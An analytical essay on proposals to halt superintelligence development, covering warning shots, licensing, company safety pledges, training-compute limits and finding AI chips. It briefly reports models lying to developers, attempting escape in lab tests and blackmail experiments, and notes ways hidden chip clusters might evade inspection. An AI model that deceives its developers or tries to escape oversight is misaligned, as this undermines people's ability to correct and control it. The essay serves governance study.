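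The argument is stronger as a claim about accumulating risk. Suppose each new generation of models had a 2 percent chance of crossing the line. The chance that at least one of five generations would cross it is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10 percent, and every safe generation would make the next one look safer than it was. Waiting makes sense if it is likely to reveal where the line is before someone crosses it. The forecasting record in computer security is discouraging on that point, though it covers only one skill and none of the tests came near a point of no return.

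Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would kill everyone even if progress towards it were slow. The possibility of a sudden leap matters to them because it might leave no time to negotiate a treaty after the danger became obvious. A late halt would also be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues point out that once a model can cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments have to control inference as well as training, which requires more invasive measures.

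### Warning shots

Governments often tighten rules after an accident, so one hope is that a limited AI disaster will frighten them into acting in time. People who study AI risk call such an event a warning shot. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another page of the resources, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "maybe" and explain why they would not rely on one.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the warning signs to be ambiguous. By August 2025, when they were writing, models had already lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and in their view the public was mostly indifferent. People could dismiss each incident because the model did it only occasionally, in a contrived scenario, or perhaps while playing a role. The next, slightly more competent attempt then no longer seems new. They also argue that harm does not grow in proportion to ability, so an AI a tenth of the way to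 superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

A clear disaster that people could learn from would probably come from a fairly weak AI, since people would not survive one caused by a superintelligence. They could therefore draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say that the real danger was misuse, and that they had to hurry to build an AI that could defend against pandemics. They might also argue that a smarter model would have noticed what the terrorist was doing.

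Yudkowsky and Soares compare two past shocks, COVID-19 and the September 11 attacks. Before the pandemic, biosecurity experts worried about laboratory leaks and about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more lethal or more infectious. As of August 2025, that research continued largely unrestricted around the world, although the mere possibility that a leak caused the pandemic might have been expected to end the riskiest experiments. After the September 11 attacks, by contrast, some American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the occasion to do it, even though Iraq had little to do with the attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a shock helps those who have prepared a response, and that governments should prepare now.

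*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, another LessWrong post, similarly finds it quite plausible that no event will meet its criteria for prompting effective action. It applies these criteria to pandemics caused by AI, military uses and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

The events of 2026 only partly fit this pessimism. After the incident in its tests, AISI published what had happened, investigated the model's behaviour and tightened the security of its evaluations. More than 1,100 AI company employees signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The reaction is no longer a "collective shrug", though no government has ordered a halt.

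### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a developer needs a government permit to train or release a powerful model, and must show that the model meets a safety standard. This improves on voluntary testing because the developer carries the burden of proof and breaks the law if it proceeds without a permit. But licensing works only if the regulator can tell a safe system from an unsafe one. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including regulators and any international standards body, knows how to align advanced AI.

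A regulator needs to be able to find out why something failed. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the US Federal Aviation Administration investigates every crash so thoroughly that it keeps fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. Their other example is spaceflight. In January 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed its three crew members during a launch rehearsal. NASA's engineers understood every component, and they traced the fire to a probable cause, damaged wiring beside a coolant line that tended to leak. Pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin had made the fire worse. NASA changed the design, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the moon succeeded.

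When a model misbehaves, by contrast, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. Yudkowsky and Soares cite sycophancy, which persisted in August 2025, months after widely reported cases of chatbots reinforcing users' delusions. The 2026 experiments described above improved the retraining considerably, but they did not provide the kind of explanation that NASA had. A licensing authority could check that a company had run the required tests and protected its model from theft, but a licence for a superintelligence would be only as reliable as those tests.

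A regulator could respond by refusing every licence until a developer proves that its system is safe. If no developer can do so, the law amounts to a ban within that country. MIRI's objection is therefore strongest against licences that companies can obtain. A strict licensing law would come close to what MIRI wants domestically, and could later let development resume without new legislation, but it would not restrict developers in other countries.

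Lawmakers can also delay rules after adopting them. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The duties mostly concern how organisations use AI in sensitive settings, so the delay has little direct bearing on superintelligence, but it shows how slowly even a modest safety law can take effect.

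### Company promises to stop

In a safety policy, a company names danger levels in advance and says what it will do when a model reaches them. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections needed at each. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

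A promise like this is useful only if the company keeps it when stopping would hurt its business, and competition makes that harm greater. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem: companies may all be safer if everyone stops, but one that stops alone falls behind its rivals and barely reduces the danger. They mention Elon Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him.

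On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. This is the clearest evidence for MIRI's view of voluntary promises, because a company that says it takes catastrophic risk seriously dropped its pledge under competitive pressure.

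The policy that replaced it relies more on disclosure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and rules for publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them. One goal was to build an internal method of finding ways around the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to do this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October, nearly three months early. However, a promise to do safety work is easier to keep than a promise to stop, because a company can do the work without falling behind its competitors.

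OpenAI's framework also uses danger levels, and "Critical" is the highest. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra that rating for cyber capability, and AISI says its December results support the rating. OpenAI responded with safeguards intended to prevent misuse rather than a halt, and GPT-6.2 Astra is publicly available. That response may be reasonable for hacking, where safeguards can stop most users and defenders can repair their systems, but not for a model that could itself defeat the safeguards.

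However, a company can still slow down without a binding promise or a law. According to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would delay its newest model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking. Johnson also reports that Amodei said the delay could grow if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Johnson describes a later release, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay to training. The difference matters to MIRI's argument because a late release does not prevent the creation of a dangerous model.

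### Why one country cannot stop alone

A national law could solve the competition problem among companies in one country, but the same problem would remain between countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months, and a joint pause with China a couple of years. These estimates are based on the present gap between leading models, and they measure how long countries outside the pause would need to reach today's American level. Nobody knows how much longer those countries would then need to build a superintelligence.

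More recent measurements suggest that the lead is still short. Many developers release open models, publishing the weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them. In 2026 AISI found that two leading Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would match the latest jumps in ability. On these figures, a six-week delay by a leading company would use up between a fifth and a third of its lead over open models.

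Such estimates could be wrong in either direction. Followers may slow down without a leader to imitate, so a unilateral pause would give researchers more time. They may also speed up if researchers and investors move to countries without a pause. In either case, researchers would gain months or a few years, and the next developer would face the same unsolved alignment problem. An American pause might still be worthwhile if it helped persuade China to join, but its value would then come from the wider agreement.

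### The argument from a 10 percent risk

The book's case against measures short of a ban depends heavily on its claim that superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. The case made by Scher and colleagues requires only about a 10 percent chance of that outcome, since nuclear regulators already act against risks hundreds of times smaller.

The 10 percent figure summarises opinions about different things. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task, so most gave a lower figure. The same year, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20 percent. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent is for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale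 of civilisation, which could include disasters that many people survive. Nuclear engineers can estimate the risk of an accident from component tests and decades of operation, but nobody has comparable data for superintelligence.

If tests and licences halved a 10 percent risk of extinction, the remaining 5 percent would still be far above anything a nuclear regulator would accept. To meet the standard of nuclear safety, they would have to cut the risk by a factor of a few hundred, to a few hundredths of a percent. A regulator would also need evidence that they had done so, and no existing evaluation can measure the risk from misalignment that precisely.

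A ban has to face the same arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance of extinction under lesser rules, *q* the chance under a ban, and *c* the additional harm that the ban causes, converted into an equivalent chance of extinction. The ban is better if

*p* − *q* > *c*

In the book's view, *p* is close to 1. A ban that worked only half the time would lower the risk by about 50 percentage points, and hardly any harm could outweigh that. If *p* is 10 percent, the same ban would lower the risk by 5 points. That is still an enormous benefit, but a government would have to take seriously the danger that enforcement leads to war or that the ban strengthens authoritarian rule. Scher and colleagues acknowledge such drawbacks but judge the AI race to be worse.

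### Lesser rules as steps towards a ban

The best argument for incremental rules is that they build abilities a ban would need. A treaty requires inspectors who understand AI, governments that share findings, and companies used to giving outsiders access to their systems. None of these existed on any scale before 2023. By May 2024 AISI had more than thirty technical researchers. It has since tested models before their release, worked with its American counterpart to assess the Chinese model Kimi K3, and met other countries' institutes in Seoul to agree on good practice. Voluntary policies can also become law. GovAI notes that company frameworks became a foundation for frontier AI rules in California, New York and the European Union.

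Incremental rules are useful even if MIRI is wrong. They reduce the harm from hacking and biological weapons whether or not superintelligence is near, and they leave people free to use AI that turns out to be harmless. If MIRI is right, the rules will also make governments better able to recognise the danger and act on it. Few politicians would vote for a worldwide halt today, so if a modest law is rejected, there may be no law at all.

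MIRI accepts part of this. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish laws that are easier to pass and serve as stepping stones from laws that would address the main danger, and say they have much more to offer on the second kind. Scher and colleagues also propose adopting their agreement in stages. They object to treating the early steps as sufficient, because chips spread and algorithms improve while governments gain experience.

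The disagreement is then mostly about time. If dangerous systems are decades away, institutions can grow gradually and become stricter as evidence accumulates. If they are a few years away, a government that waits for its testers to find a dangerous model may act too late, even if it has the necessary inspectors. Scher and colleagues therefore want the binding limit to apply to the amount of computation in a training run. A developer can calculate that amount before the run starts, while testers can measure a model's abilities only once it exists.

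## Setting the limits on training

Under the draft agreement, anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without telling the authorities. A developer who wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval first and must accept monitoring. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, states must prevent the training. Post-training, which here mainly means further training of models that predate the agreement, has a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP.

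### The rules and their exceptions

Article II defines training as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters. That includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a finished model with new examples. Writing better prompts does not count, because it does not change the parameters. Developers also cannot lower their total by using less precise arithmetic, because an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, even though a chip performs it in about half the time.

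Article IV requires a state to report every run above 10²² FLOP before it begins, with the code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China, present at the site, must approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, which the agreement's technical body maintains. That body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour.

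The treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website is looser than the draft agreement. If its agency does not respond to a report within 30 days, the developer may go ahead, though the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes. The agency also keeps information about a run confidential unless it finds a violation, whereas the draft agreement passes the information to the United States and China. Under the draft agreement, American and Chinese inspectors would examine the code of a company in India or France, and either could veto its project. Scher and colleagues concede that verification risks leaking sensitive information.

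Both texts allow exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that the head of the technical body considers safe. An excepted model could be trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, and one below that would be presumed approved. Under the draft agreement, the United States or China can veto an exception, while the website treaty requires a two-thirds vote of its council.

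Article IV gives no test for telling a narrow model from a general one, so a company might try to pass off a general-purpose model as a medical one. Inspectors could often spot this from the training data, since a driving model trained mostly on books and computer code would stand out. A medical model that needs broad scientific knowledge to be useful would be harder to judge.

The 10²³ FLOP limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of these, so governments could not stop people from running them but could still stop large modifications. The definitions do not specify whether several runs on the same model count toward the limits together. Someone might therefore try to split a large run into many runs of just under 10²² FLOP, none of which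 would need approval. Article VIII restricts training methods designed to evade the limits, which may cover such splitting, but an explicit rule for adding up runs would be safer.

### Computation as a stand-in for capability

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, and settle for computation because developers can calculate it in advance. A common approximation for language models is

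FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the words and word fragments that the model processes in training. A model with 70 billion parameters could process about 24 billion tokens before reaching 10²² FLOP, and 2.4 trillion before reaching 10²⁴.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes how regulators increasingly rely on such thresholds to identify models of potential concern. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, considers them among the best options available for picking out models that need further scrutiny. The draft agreement uses 10²² FLOP in this way, as a trigger for inspection. But at 10²⁴ FLOP it prohibits training unless the developer has an exception, so the cases in which computation is a poor guide to capability are more serious.

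Two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ greatly if one has better data or a better method. A model can also improve after training, in ways that a limit on training does not restrict. OpenAI's o-series, which began in 2024, gets better results by using more computation on each answer, and users sometimes discover prompts that bring out abilities nobody had noticed. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan depends on AI continuing to need large training runs, and that the shift towards computation at the time of use may be an early sign that this need is changing.

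The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a cautious guess. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* starts from "fundamental uncertainty" about how much computation would be dangerous. Training DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the agreement sets the limit slightly below that to leave a margin for better algorithms. Models trained with 10²² FLOP had so far appeared harmless.

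Even so, nobody can rule out that training a superintelligence would take far less compute. If 10²⁰ FLOP were enough, a single H100 could do the training in little more than a day, and no realistic inspection system could prevent it. The limits can work only if training a superintelligence takes much more compute than that.

### From FLOP to chips and days

A limit on FLOP is hard to enforce if anyone can reach it quickly on hardware that nobody watches. The draft agreement therefore also limits unmonitored chips, to 16 H100-equivalents. The time a run takes is

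time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. At 8-bit precision an H100 has a peak speed of about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, twice its speed at 16 bits. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then perform

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

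and reach 10²² FLOP after about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. They need a hundred times as long, about two years, to reach 10²⁴. The same calculation for other numbers of chips gives:

| H100 chips | 10²² FLOP (approval needed) | 10²³ FLOP (post-training limit) | 10²⁴ FLOP (training limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.6 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |

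A data centre with 10,000 chips could break the main limit in little more than a day, so the agreement requires continuous monitoring of large sites. Sixteen chips in a private building could also break the limit, but the owner would have to run them for two years without anyone noticing.

The protection is weaker for existing models. Sixteen unmonitored chips would reach the post-training limit in about ten weeks, so someone could secretly modify a downloaded model fairly extensively. A very large model might not fit on so few chips, or might run inefficiently on them, but the chip limit alone does not make such a violation impractical.

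Chips count together toward the limit if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on the same task over a network. Owners therefore cannot get around the limit by putting several small sets of chips side by side. For example, three standard servers with eight H100s each in one building would be a covered chip cluster.

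### The dispute over eight GPUs

The book sets the threshold at eight GPUs (graphics processing units), the type of chip that includes the H100. This proposal attracted more attention than almost any other detail of the plan. Collier (2025), in *More Was Possible*, a critical review in the magazine Asterisk, says it would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* similarly describes a ban on possessing more than eight without oversight. In online discussions, people often shorten this to a ban on owning more than eight GPUs. Defenders of the book call that a straw man, because eight is only the point at which monitoring would begin.

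Yudkowsky and Soares suggest setting the threshold at eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024 and making it illegal to have "nine GPUs that powerful in your garage, unmonitored by the international authority". Under this rule, a company could own thousands of the chips in an inspected data centre, but someone who kept nine unmonitored would be committing a crime even without training anything.

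In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page of the book's online resources, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Yes" and agree that something would be lost. They think the loss would be small, since nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, and they would rather set the limit too low than so high that everyone dies.

For a private owner of chips, monitoring may differ little from a ban. An international authority is unlikely to station inspectors in private homes. Scher and colleagues expect that small sets of chips may have to move to a larger data centre. The owners would still own the chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers do, but they would lose physical control and some privacy.

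Collier also reports that more mainstream AI safety organisations think the book's policies would be impossible to implement and would ruin the world economy. The garage rule alone could hardly ruin the economy, because so few people own such equipment. The serious economic cost would come from banning companies from training better models.

Scher and colleagues chose 16, twice the book's number, to balance several aims. Sixteen chips make a run to the main limit impractically slow, and very few individuals own that many, since a set cost around $500,000 in mid-2025. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. They think inspectors could find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but that the search may become quite difficult below 100. They leave open a later reduction to eight, which would lengthen a secret run to the main limit from two years to four, but would require inspectors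 to find sets of chips as small as two ordinary servers.

Some people consider even a limit of 16 chips too strict. A commenter on the proposal suggested allowing about 64, pointing out that the largest runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP without causing a catastrophe. At the speed calculated above, 16 chips would need a thousand years to match such a run. Most of the disagreement comes from the training limit, which is 500 times lower than the computation those runs used. The runs show that this much computation was survivable with the methods of the time, but they are weaker evidence about the methods of ten or twenty years later, which a long ban would also have to withstand.

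### Models and users in 2026

When the draft agreement came out, the leading models already exceeded its training limit. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B had taken four and five times as much computation as it allows. Developers often keep the figures for newer models secret, but training costs allow a rough estimate. A run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP takes one H100 about 280,000 hours at the speed assumed above, which would cost only $1.4 million even at $5 per hour. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), a blog post defending a different plan for controlling chips, the latest open models cost more than $100 million to train. If only a tenth of that paid for computation in the final run, they would have used about seven times the limit. The best closed models are very likely further above it.

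The draft agreement would not require anyone to delete these models. People could keep using existing chatbots and coding agents on monitored chips, but companies could not train larger successors or substantially upgrade the old models through post-training. The companies at the frontier would therefore lose the most. Start-ups and universities could still train models using between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but only with approved methods and after both governments had agreed.

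The limit would have little effect on most people who adapt existing models. By the approximation above, a company could fine-tune a model of 70 billion parameters on 24 billion tokens without approval. That is far more text than it would usually need to teach the model the company's procedures. Alignment researchers could also run some experiments freely. Training on the 10,000 examples used in the blackmail experiments of 2026 would almost certainly take less than 10²² FLOP, although larger experiments would need approval.

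The chip limit would let people keep more gaming graphics cards than the phrase "eight GPUs" suggests. A powerful card might count as an AI chip, because the definition includes hardware that someone could effectively repurpose for AI, but the limit applies to the chips' combined speed. If such a card were a third as fast as an H100, a person could keep 48 of them at home.

### Revising the limits

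The most common criticism of computation thresholds is that they become less effective as algorithms improve. The agreement bases its safety margin on the algorithms of mid-2025, and more than a year of progress since then has reduced that margin. A government would need to recheck the thresholds before signing the agreement now.

Scher and colleagues propose a procedure for revising the limits. Under Article XIII, the technical body can test models trained within the limits to learn what a given amount of computation now achieves. If waiting would pose a security risk, the body's head can change the thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Every three years, a conference of all the parties reviews how the agreement is working.

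This is much faster than amending an ordinary treaty, but the United States and China can each veto a change. Scher and colleagues value the veto as protection against pressure to relax the rules, though it would also let either country block a stricter limit that its companies disliked. In the website treaty, a majority of the members present at the fifteen-member council could keep the change in force. The technical body would also learn little from declared models about a method developed in secret.

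Lowering the training limit would also mean lowering the limit on unmonitored chips. Suppose better algorithms made 10²³ FLOP as dangerous as 10²⁴ is now. Sixteen unmonitored chips could perform 10²³ FLOP in 73 days. To restore the two-year delay, the authorities would have to cut the chip limit by a factor of ten, to 1.6 H100-equivalents. They would then have to look for pairs of chips, and the drafters already expect sets of 16 to be hard to find.

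## Finding AI chips and gathering them under inspection

Inspectors can't enforce training limits on chips they don't know about, so Article V of the draft agreement requires each state to find every covered chip cluster (any set of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents) on its territory and bring it into a declared site open to inspection. Article VI applies to chips that factories haven't made yet.

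Some other plans track only new chips, which will soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues include the old ones because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also think voluntary declarations would not be enough, because some owners would refuse and the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

### Declaring, moving and destroying chips

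Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state must give the technical body a register of its covered clusters. The register lists where the chips are, their type and number, how they connect to each other and, where possible, their serial numbers. The state updates it at least every 90 days. Other member states help monitor the process by inspecting sites, checking inventories against documents and accompanying local authorities when they move chips. If a state keeps its chips in too many places to monitor, the technical body can require it to keep them in fewer places.

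A state must give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, even within the country, and wait for the technical body's approval. A broken chip counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction, and nobody may salvage parts from it without permission. Without this rule, an owner could write off chips as scrap and have them repaired for use elsewhere. Inspectors would also need to know that a declared site has no hidden rooms. For this, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests adapting the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of verifying design information for nuclear facilities.

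Chips can remain private property. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can usually stay where they are, once the authorities have added monitoring and physical security. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move them into a manageable number of shared, secure sites. Appendix D has no general rule for the sizes in between. Governments could buy chips or offer owners cheap electricity to encourage cooperation. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take chips by eminent domain, which requires it to pay compensation.

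The treaty on the book's website treats ownership the same way, according to its notes in *Article V Chip Consolidation*. Another reason for consolidation in both texts is that it makes the chips easier to destroy (in the website notes) or disable (in the draft agreement) if a state breaks the rules.

Inspectors have to gather the chips physically because they cannot yet track them reliably from a distance. Chip makers could release software that reports a chip's location, but owners could decline to install it, and a capable state could probably defeat it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates secure location tracking built into the hardware as low in technological readiness, meaning it does not yet have a working prototype, and gives periodic inspections of data centres its highest rating.

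### The timetable

Appendix D starts with the largest clusters, which could break the training limit fastest and are the easiest to find.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Deadline for monitoring | Time for a cluster at the lower bound to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Most useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | Satellite images, electricity data, sales records, inspections |
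| Over 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | Sales records, inspections, interviews with builders and technicians |
| Over 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | Mandatory reporting, inspections, interviews, sting operations |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 2 years | Mandatory reporting, compensation, sting operations, black-market monitoring |

Each deadline is close to the time the smallest cluster in its row would need to reach the main training limit. Larger clusters in the same row would reach it much sooner. A hidden cluster of 900 chips would need 13 days, so it could complete seven forbidden runs before day 100. But owners must report every covered cluster from day 1, so only someone already breaking the law would gain from the later deadlines.

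The day 1 target is realistic only if governments prepare. Scher and colleagues want authorities to track clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, prepare secure sites and train staff before the agreement takes effect. On the first day, personnel would go to the major data centres to stop anyone from removing chips. This would immediately put a large share of the world's chips under watch, because ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI computing, estimates in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

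Inspecting only the leading AI developers would miss most of the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the five developers it tracks used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, out of an estimated 16 million in operation worldwide. The rest ran advertising systems or served cloud customers, smaller companies and other users, most of whom have never dealt with an AI regulator.

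The timetable in Appendix D conflicts with Article V of the treaty. The article gives each state 120 days to locate, inventory and consolidate all its covered clusters, but the appendix allows two years for the smallest. A state that found an undeclared set of 20 chips in the tenth month would be in breach of the article even though it was on the appendix's schedule.

The two deadlines can be reconciled if the 120 days are for registering and moving the chips that owners declare, and the two years are for finding the ones they don't. Appendix D supports this reading, since under Appendix D, owners should have reported every covered cluster by day 100. But Article V doesn't distinguish between declared and undeclared chips. Even for declared chips, 120 days may be too short, because Scher and colleagues concede that the receiving data centres might first have to build more capacity. The simplest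 fix would be to write both deadlines into Article V.

The commentary on Article V mentions a slower alternative, in which states would have 10 days to centralise clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents, another 30 days for those above 10,000, and so on for smaller clusters. This would give intelligence services time to improve their methods, but it would also give states more time to hide chips. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a precedent for limiting a treaty to what its members can check. It left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect.

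### Electricity, fuel and cooling

An H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city. It needs large transmission lines, which satellites can see. Burying the lines would be slow, and the digging would be visible too. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit every site with very high power use, including aluminium smelters and desalination plants, to make sure nobody has converted one into a data centre.

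A state could also generate the power on site. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the Cheyenne Mountain Complex, an American military bunker whose diesel generators could probably run about 10,000 of the most advanced chips. They estimate that running that many chips would take about one tank truck of fuel a day, and that 200,000 chips would take 20 trucks a day.

The estimate is about right. At 700 watts each, 10,000 chips use 168 megawatt-hours a day. A diesel generator produces roughly 4 kilowatt-hours per litre, so the chips need about 42,000 litres, or one large tank truck. Cooling and other equipment could raise this to a truck and a half. A truck or two a day would hardly stand out at a large military base, though Yudkowsky and Soares say the deliveries would be noticeable. Running 200,000 chips would take twenty or more trucks a day, which would be much harder to explain. The fuel argument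 is good evidence that nobody could secretly run that many chips on diesel, but it is weak evidence that nobody could run 10,000.

Cooling equipment is the other main sign. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how visible it is at sites of different sizes. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and typically needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the site can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket. At 100, everything fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

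Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that this is a single study based on open research, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Electricity records are less useful for finding small clusters than large data centres. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. That is probably an undercount, but inspectors could visit a few thousand sites. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents draws about as much power as a mid-sized commercial building, and there are millions of such buildings, too many to inspect.

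Satellites can produce a list of candidate sites, but inspectors still have to go inside to establish whether they hold AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its analysts look for a combination of cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They warn that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling equipment outside, yet can house tens of thousands of the company's AI chips.

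### Following new chips from the factory

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. NVIDIA designs the vast majority of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculations, and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Probably only two or three factories support the process used to make most AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Each machine is the size of a school bus and weighs about 200 tons. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate production of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies an AI chip with data.

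Under Article VI, monitoring begins when companies make the processor and the memory, and continues through testing, packaging, assembly and sale until someone installs the chip in a declared data centre. A factory that the technical body cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips. It could still make phone chips, because inspectors can tell them apart from AI chips, which have large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

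Member states could normally sell chips to each other, with the technical body tracking every sale, but it would normally refuse sales to nonsignatories. The rules for chip-making equipment would be stricter, and even a sale between members would need the agreement of both the United States and China. This is because chips typically last only a few years, but a state that joined, built up its own chip industry and then left could keep making them for much longer. The United States and China could also cap total chip production each year, to prevent a state from stockpiling chips for a later breakout.

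Finding the chips and gathering them under inspection is the strongest part of the plan. Yudkowsky and Soares think even technologically advanced countries would need more than a decade to replicate the AI chip supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that nobody could now secretly build a factory for leading AI chips. If monitoring failed, governments could still halt production at the few plants that make the chips. Someone might steal chips in transit, but each theft would leave a gap in the records.

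Barnett and colleagues describe a simpler plan that would stop production of new AI chips. Rival states could check this easily because they would only have to confirm that the most advanced factories had shut down or were making something else, rather than track millions of chips. Scher and colleagues keep this plan as a fallback in case monitoring chips or controlling smuggling proves infeasible. They prefer to let production continue because new chips are useful for running existing models. A production halt would also not affect chips already sold.

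### Chips already sold

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total sales of AI chips by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Its *Data Insights* reported in January 2026 that world capacity was doubling every seven months. If that rate continued, the total would be around 60 million by December 2026, and about two-thirds of the chips would have been sold after the draft agreement came out.

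Much of this growth is at sites that are very easy to spot. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents and draws 1,246 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. Sites like these add to the first day's work without making it a more difficult kind of task.

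The chips outside such sites are the problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its data to the company that owned them. Another 1.1 million belonged to Chinese owners that it did not list separately, and about 3.4 million to other companies, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which they treat as an approximate upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

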